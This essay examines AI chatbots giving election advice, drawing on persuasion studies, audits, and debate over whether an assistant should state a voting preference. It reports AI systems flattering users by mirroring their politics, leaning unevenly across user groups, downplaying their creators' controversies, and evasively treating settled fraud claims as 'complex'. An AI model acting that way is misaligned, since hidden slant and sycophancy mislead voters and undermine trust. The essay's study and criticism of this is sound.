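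Search engines are a closer technical comparison. In 2015 the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that biased rankings on a mock search engine could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. Like the chatbot experiments, theirs mostly measured what happens when people pay attention to one source in an artificial setting, and undecided voters are easier to move than the electorate as a whole. A chatbot's bias may be harder to avoid because it gives one answer instead of a page of links, but most people still use search far more for election information.

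Voting advice applications are the best comparison for matched recommendations. In a 2021 review of 22 studies, Simon Munzert and Sebastian Ramirez-Ruiz found that people who used these tools were more likely to vote and to change their choice. The effects were weaker in experiments, which suggests that part of the measured effect comes from who chooses to use the tools. Wahl-O-Mat, which uses a fixed, public method, shows that one tool can serve millions of voters without alarming most people.

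A changed vote isn't necessarily worse. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, the model's advice to just under 70% of voters agreed with a calculation based on experts' ratings of the parties. Following the model's advice would have most improved the match between voters and parties among people with little education or interest in politics. The formula counts voters who find a better match the same as voters misled by a biased answer.

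### The sceptical case and its limits

Simon and Altay (2025) make the fullest argument against worrying about AI persuasion in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, which predates most of these experiments. They argue that voters' existing party loyalties, social ties and material interests outweigh almost any message. They cite a review of field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on general-election choices at zero. In another study, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 American election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

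Simon and Altay make a similar point about people who form close bonds with a chatbot. Even long-term romantic partners rarely change each other's political views, so it would be surprising if a chatbot did much better. They accept that a company might manipulate its own chatbot for political reasons, but expect people to notice all but the subtlest attempts.

The obvious objection is that the persuasion experiments of December 2025 found larger effects than most advertising has. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, answers that the *Science* study paid people to talk to the chatbots, whereas outside an experiment they could ignore the chatbot or dismiss what it told them. The eight-week field experiment largely supports him. But users' suspicions rose only slightly in that experiment, which gives less support to the idea that people would catch a company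 trying to sway them. When Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in May 2025, the public noticed because it did so in unrelated conversations, such as ones about baseball.

Evidence from advertising is also a weaker guide to voters who ask for advice. Most people who see an advertisement didn't ask for it, whereas Mia Taylor asked Claude for a name. The average effect of zero comes from general elections, not from primaries or non-partisan local races, where voters can't rely on party labels.

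Suppose 20,000 people vote in a school board race and 10% of them ask a chatbot whom to vote for. If 80% of those who ask get an answer that favours a candidate, the answers favour one candidate over the other by 60 percentage points, and 30% of the answers change a vote, then the chatbot shifts a net 288 votes to the favoured candidate and changes the margin by 576. These inputs are invented, but none seems absurd for a race in which most voters recognise neither candidate.

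Another reply to the sceptics is that the main risk may come from the speed and coordination of AI-generated content rather than the power of any single message, as the University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their 2026 study of expert persuaders, add that AI companies could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A company could do this openly. Only a small share of voters now ask for advice, which limits this influence, but that is the part of the sceptics' case most likely to weaken as more people use chatbots.

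Simon worries more about trust. He argues that if people believe AI is deciding elections, they may lose faith in the results even when its effect is tiny. A candidate who lost by 400 votes could plausibly blame a chatbot, and only the company would have the conversations needed to check that claim.

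## Should an AI assistant ever say how it would vote?

Even if a chatbot changes few votes, its voting advice could still be inappropriate. That depends largely on whether the advice is based on the user's values or the chatbot's. Claude's advice to Mia Taylor served her own aims. If Claude had said that it would itself vote for Karen Bass, it would have supplied the values as well as the research. Most objections to AI voting advice are stronger against a stated preference like that than against a recommendation matched to the user's values.

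### Objections to a stated preference

The obvious worry is that one company's model talks to millions of people in private, and the same lean can run through all of those conversations. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, argues that whoever controls a model's political behaviour controls a form of speech that can change without notice and that no outsider checks. Newspapers and celebrities also reach millions, and on current evidence most voters would ignore a chatbot's choice. But Brandt's campaign can read and answer an editorial for Alvarez, which it can't do with an argument made in a private chat. The voter also loses little if the chatbot withholds its preference, since it can still set out the facts and arguments on each side.

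A chatbot also has nothing at stake. A neighbour who recommends a mayor will have to live under that mayor, and a newspaper that endorses a corrupt candidate may lose readers. Stephanie Brandl, who led the Danish tests, also says in the University of Copenhagen announcement that voters can hardly assess a chatbot's recommendation critically, because they can't see which data and assumptions produced it. Many people, however, want an adviser with no stake. Robert Siebelink compared Claude to a political expert who had sat down with him over coffee, and doctors give good advice about illnesses they will never have. But a doctor answers to a licensing board for bad advice, and no comparable body oversees a chatbot's opinion of a mayor. The company behind the chatbot does have a stake, because the winners may regulate it.

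That gives the owner a reason to influence the answer. Finke and Casper (2026) report in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems play down their creators' controversies. Erikson also worries about governments, since many popular chatbots are American and the US government could use orders or legislation to interfere in other countries' elections. A defender of stated preferences can fairly reply that an owner barred from having the chatbot endorse Brandt can still have it describe him more warmly, which is harder to notice. A rule against stated preferences would not prevent this, but outsiders could easily check for violations, because one saved conversation can show that a chatbot named a favourite, while proving a slanted tone may take hundreds.

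Users may also mistake a chatbot's preference for an impartial finding. In Hsu's article, the MIT researcher Adam Berinsky warned voters about treating AI as a neutral source. The Transmitter describes experiments in which people often called flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair" even when the chatbots had echoed their views.

Some people are less trusting. According to The New Republic, researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate chatbots' political answers, and the raters, including Democrats, thought nearly every major model leaned left. But people may notice bias less when they are using a chatbot to finish a task. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the University of Washington experiment on obscure issues, only 54% of the people given deliberately biased chatbots recognised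 the bias.

Some professions handle a similar problem by keeping quiet about their politics. The code of conduct for American federal judges bars them from publicly endorsing candidates, the Hatch Act restricts civil servants' political activity, and many teachers avoid telling a class how they vote. People of every political view have to deal with these professionals, and someone might doubt the fairness of a judge who had campaigned for a candidate they opposed. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) compare AI with the media, government and universities, citing the University of Chicago's 1967 Kalven report.

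The comparison is imperfect, because a chatbot's users can close the app, while people in court can't choose a different judge halfway through a trial. A teacher can also put up a sign for Brandt in her front garden, outside her job, but everything a chatbot says is part of its job. And the Kalven committee wanted the university to stay neutral so that its professors and students could speak freely, a reason that doesn't apply to a chatbot. Still, someone who uses the same assistant for tax forms and medical worries has good reason to want it to stay out of party politics, as they would want a civil servant to.

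### Arguments for answering

Adults may reasonably ask an adviser what it thinks. In one of the University of Washington tasks, people divided a city's budget with a chatbot's help, and 48% asked for its opinion. About 6% did so when they were just learning about a topic.

In *Use AI This Election* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes using Claude to research California's June primary based on his own views. He then asked it to ignore those views and say whom it would recommend for almost his whole ballot. Claude changed four of its picks, and Alexander liked three of the new ones better. He doubted that the new picks were Claude's own opinions, if it has any.

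Users may ask an AI assistant how it would vote, but it doesn't have to answer. It should treat users equally, though, and some current chatbots don't. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked for the chatbot's position on a topic and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took the same position as each user, Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone, and Grok went along only with conservatives. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Every system went along with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so any restraint on abortion was due to policy rather than an inability to answer.

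Newspapers have endorsed candidates for well over a century. Alexander would trust Claude's endorsement over a newspaper's if he had no time for research. But a newspaper publishes its endorsement under its own name, gives every reader the same reasons and often has a slant that readers know about. One person can still decide the matter, as when the owners of the Los Angeles Times and the Washington Post stopped their papers from endorsing Kamala Harris in 2024. An AI company could likewise publish its endorsements on a web page, where rivals could read and answer them, and have its chatbot link to the page when asked. That would address the complaint about private persuasion, but the company's owner would still have the final say.

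A more philosophical argument is that a chatbot can't avoid taking sides, so it may as well do so openly. Fisher and colleagues point out in their paper on neutrality that inaction tends to favour the stronger side, and that a moderate position between left and right is also a political position. Andrew Hall, the Stanford academic behind Free Systems, criticises chatbots that list candidates' claims and leave the voter to sort them out. He calls this "an absence of a position" and attributes it to a wish to avoid controversy. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta and Forum AI.

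Such caution can mislead. In a 2024 test reported in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Claude called allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 "a complex political issue", although several official reviews had upheld Joe Biden's victory there.

Claude could have avoided that mistake by stating the facts without preferring any candidate. Perfect neutrality is impossible, but that doesn't mean a model should take sides. Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, so a developer can move closer to it without fully achieving it.

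### Is it honest to decline?

The argument from candour is harder to dismiss. Suppose tests show that a chatbot leans towards Brandt, and a voter asks how it would vote. If it declines to answer, the lean may still affect everything else it writes about the race, and the voter won't know.

Declining to share an opinion is different from denying that you have one. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reproduces an instruction that tells a model it can decline to share its political opinions, as a person might in a professional setting, but need not deny having them. The table shows how this distinction applies to the model that leans towards Brandt.

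| Reply | Is it honest? |
|---|---|
| "I don't tell people how I would vote." | Literally yes, since it leaves open whether the model has a lean |
| "I have no political opinions." | Doubtful, because many users would conclude that the model has no lean |
| "My answers favour neither candidate." | No, if the lean affects the answers |
| "In tests, my answers tended to favour Brandt's party. I won't choose for you, but keep that in mind." | Yes, if the tests covered similar questions |

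OpenAI's guidelines allow a reply like the second one on affirmative action. A company could defend it by arguing that software has no beliefs. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's ideology as a stable pattern in the positions it expresses, much as political scientists infer a senator's ideology from votes. By this definition, a model can have a political lean without believing anything. That lean may affect the advice the voter gets, so "I have no political opinions" can mislead even if it is literally true.

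The plain refusal can also mislead. A voter who assumes that software is neutral may well take a chatbot's refusal to mean that it has no preference, though nobody would conclude that about a judge who won't say how she votes. If the company knows that the chatbot leans politically and lets the voter believe otherwise, it is arguably deceiving the voter by silence, even though the chatbot has said nothing false.

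This lean matters more if it affects the answers people normally get, and the evidence on that is mixed. Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss policy issues with various models. Models told to argue for one side moved opinions by over 10 percentage points more than models without such instructions, which had no detectable effect. In the University of Washington experiment, however, even the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on topics that liberals tend to support. That chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and had refused to take a position on 76% of the questions in a political test. The result suggests that declining to give opinions doesn't guarantee a neutral effect.

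Having the chatbot announce a favourite would be a poor way to disclose its political lean. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters. The models looked fairly moderate overall because strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out. A model might therefore lean towards Brandt on housing and Alvarez on policing, and its answer could also depend on what the user had revealed about themselves. A company could disclose the lean more accurately, without the chatbot stating a preference, by publishing its test results for each topic and having the chatbot refer to them.

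### Does disclosing a lean reduce its influence?

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans each talk with a GPT-4.1 chatbot about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told the chatbot to argue truthfully for the view most academic economists hold. Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data was skewed against their party's views. Others also read about donations or remarks suggesting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured the other party.

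| What participants read first | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|
| General notice that AI can be biased | No detectable effect |
| Training data skewed against their party | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 28% |

The chatbot therefore kept about 72% of its influence even with the strongest warning. Participants who read that warning also argued more with the chatbot, although it was defending mainstream economics. Disclosing a chatbot's political lean can make people resist good information as well as bad. The researchers didn't test what happens when people learn that a model leans towards their own party, which might make them trust it more.

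*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI tool that suggested slanted ways to continue their text. Their attitudes moved towards the tool's position, and warning them before or after they wrote made no difference. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, calls such influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

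The biased chatbots in the University of Washington experiment influenced people who noticed the bias about as much as people who didn't. This supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because the sample was small and the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed.

These differences may arise because people can argue with a chatbot that openly tries to persuade them, while a suggested phrase gives them little to argue against. Naming the direction of the bias may also help, although Orchinik and Rand reduced persuasion with a short general warning. None of these researchers had a chatbot say which candidate it preferred and then advise a voter, so the effect of doing this is unknown. Voters are entitled to be told about a known lean, so companies have a good reason to disclose it, but they shouldn't expect disclosure to cancel its influence.

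### Help with a long ballot

Matched recommendations avoid many of these problems because the voter supplies the values. The main argument for them is that in many races people otherwise vote with very little information. In the election for head of California's public school system, Claude described eight candidates to Alexander and recommended Al Muratsuchi, who had co-written a law funding phonics teaching, because Alexander had listed a writer who champions phonics among his favourites. On a local tax for community colleges, Claude told him something few voters would have found out for themselves, that a flooring company with contracts from the college district had given the campaign $75,000, about half the money it had raised.

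Alexander graded Claude's advice on ten difficult races, giving it five As for picking the candidate he eventually voted for, three Bs for picking his second choice and two Cs for picks he disagreed with but could understand. He estimated that AI made him about 50% happier with his choices. But the grades measure agreement with Alexander, who had read the advice before voting, so a chatbot that flattered him could have earned ten As. The schools race is better evidence that the advice was useful, because he used it as a starting point for more research and voted for someone else.

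Erikson makes a broader case for access. Party platforms are hard to use without some background knowledge, and questionnaires such as Vote Compass tend to attract educated people who already follow politics. A chatbot can start from whatever the voter knows.

Official guides could be better. California's guide for November 2024 was 144 pages long. Of the participants in Ash and colleagues' study who had received it, 54% said they usually or always read it, and 44% found it clear. Participants who knew little about a measure found it less of a burden to learn more with the chatbot based on that guide, but only if they had been shown how well they had done with the chatbot's help.

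It is less clear whether chatbots reach the people questionnaires miss. In the Change Research poll, voters who had not yet chosen a party for Congress were less likely than others to expect to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Rikki Powers, already a diligent researcher, hardly needed one to become interested in politics.

The voters who most need help with an obscure race are also the least able to spot mistakes in that help. Bloomberg reported that factual errors were common in the election answers Forum AI tested, and chatbots also match voters to the wrong parties. But the alternatives may be no better. Yamil Velez said in the article The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate.

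Flattery is harder to correct because it feels like good service. Timoneda explains that companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Alexander had a related problem when he described himself as a liberal who wanted more housing. Claude treated him almost as a single-issue voter and steered him away from Republicans.

A chatbot that bases its recommendation on a voter's values is flattering the voter only if it also goes along with their factual mistakes. Hall similarly thinks a good adviser accepts the values a user declares and doesn't infer others. It also checks candidates' promises against their records, separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, and admits what it doesn't know.

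Asking the voter more questions could also help. Sarah Cen, one of the researchers behind a large study of chatbots' election answers, told Fortune (2025) that it could be better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape the rest. By asking a few questions about schools or crime, Claude might have learned that Alexander cared about more than housing.

Finally, he asked for picks that ignored his views, which was another way to check for flattery. That check is probably the best practical argument for letting a chatbot state a preference when asked. But one blogger's ballot is weak evidence, and he could have done a similar check by asking for the best case against each candidate Claude had recommended.

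Some of Alexander's readers raised the more basic objection that if many people defer to chatbots, small choices in training could have large political effects, and a company could explain away any slant as an attempt to give better advice. Answering them requires evidence from outside the company.

### Audits instead of a ban

Erikson wants independent audits instead of a ban like Brazil's. Companies would have to write policies on voting advice, and auditors would examine those policies, the safeguards around them and the quality of the advice. She would prefer a politically independent agency to oversee this, but countries such as Canada don't have a suitable one. Until they do, universities or civil society groups could carry out the audits if governments or companies gave them money and access to data. Governments could also require companies to hire outside auditors. In September 2024,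 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required independent audits of AI models.

Few voters would read an audit, but Erikson expects journalists to report the results, as they did with the Dutch tests, and companies to improve their products to keep users. An audit also has to be large enough to rule out chance. Suppose an auditor invents 1,000 voters who fit Alvarez and Brandt equally well. A chatbot that breaks ties at random would recommend Alvarez to about 500 of them, with a standard deviation of about 16. If it recommended her to 600, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. With 100 voters, the standard deviation would be 5, so 60 recommendations for Alvarez would be much weaker evidence against chance.

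Audits go out of date quickly. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. An auditor who tested only the older version, or only one kind of user, would have missed the change. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors might also get lenient ones.

Deciding what counts as bias is the hardest part. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy under which steering a chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" could count as deceiving consumers. The New Republic objects that the Trump administration would then decide what "ideological" means. The same concern would apply to any auditor with a political loyalty.

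Factual accuracy is easier to audit. In a 2024 test, Proof News had experts rate chatbots' answers to election questions, and a majority of the experts rated about half of the answers inaccurate. One inaccurate answer was that Californians could vote by text message. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned audit that would also cover neutrality. It would compare leading models with VoteMate, a non-profit's nonpartisan ballot assistant, and record which election questions each one answers.

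### Four policies for one voter

Suppose a voter named Dana has ten minutes to spare and writes to a chatbot, "I rent, and housing costs matter most to me. Who should I vote for as mayor?" The candidates are again Alvarez and Brandt. The company could choose among four policies for its chatbot.

| Policy | Reply to Dana | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "I can't help with choosing a candidate." | The chatbot can't steer her, and the rule is easy to check | She gets no help and may turn to a worse source |
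| Compare only | "Alvarez would cap rent rises. Brandt would allow more building. Here are the arguments for each." | She learns about both plans and makes the choice herself | She has to work out which plan suits her, and the selection of arguments can still be slanted |
| Match and show the reasoning | "If you mainly want to limit your own rent rises soon, Alvarez fits better. If you care more about the supply of homes, Brandt may fit better." | She gets a usable answer and can correct the assumptions behind it | A factual error or a wrong guess about her priorities can point her to the wrong candidate |
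| State a preference on request | "I would vote for Brandt, because I think new building matters more in the long run." | She gets a direct answer and a view that may challenge her own | The model's priorities replace hers, and the same priorities may reach every other voter who asks |

In their paper on neutrality, Fisher and colleagues rate similar approaches on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. They rate refusal as safe, clear and fair, but not useful, and say it gives the user little control. Presenting several reasonable views is useful and fair and gives the user control, but the answers can be long and confusing. A biased answer that is openly labelled as biased is useful and clear, but not fair or safe.

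Dana's question illustrates why a chatbot should explain its reasoning. DiGiuseppe and Robison class the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing as an economic misconception. A chatbot that matched her to Alvarez just because both of them care about rent would hide that objection. But the economists' view doesn't determine how she should vote, because she may care more about staying in her present flat than about the city's housing supply. A good chatbot would mention the evidence and leave that choice to her.

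For Dana, matching with visible reasoning seems the best of the four. A stated preference would add little except the model's own weighting of her present rent against future building, which she is the best person to decide. A plain comparison would be safer in a school board race where the only source is each candidate's website, since the chatbot would have too little evidence for a match. Matching also requires knowing what Dana cares about. If she had written only "Who should I vote for?", the chatbot would have to ask about her priorities first, because any name it gave would rest on priorities she hadn't chosen.
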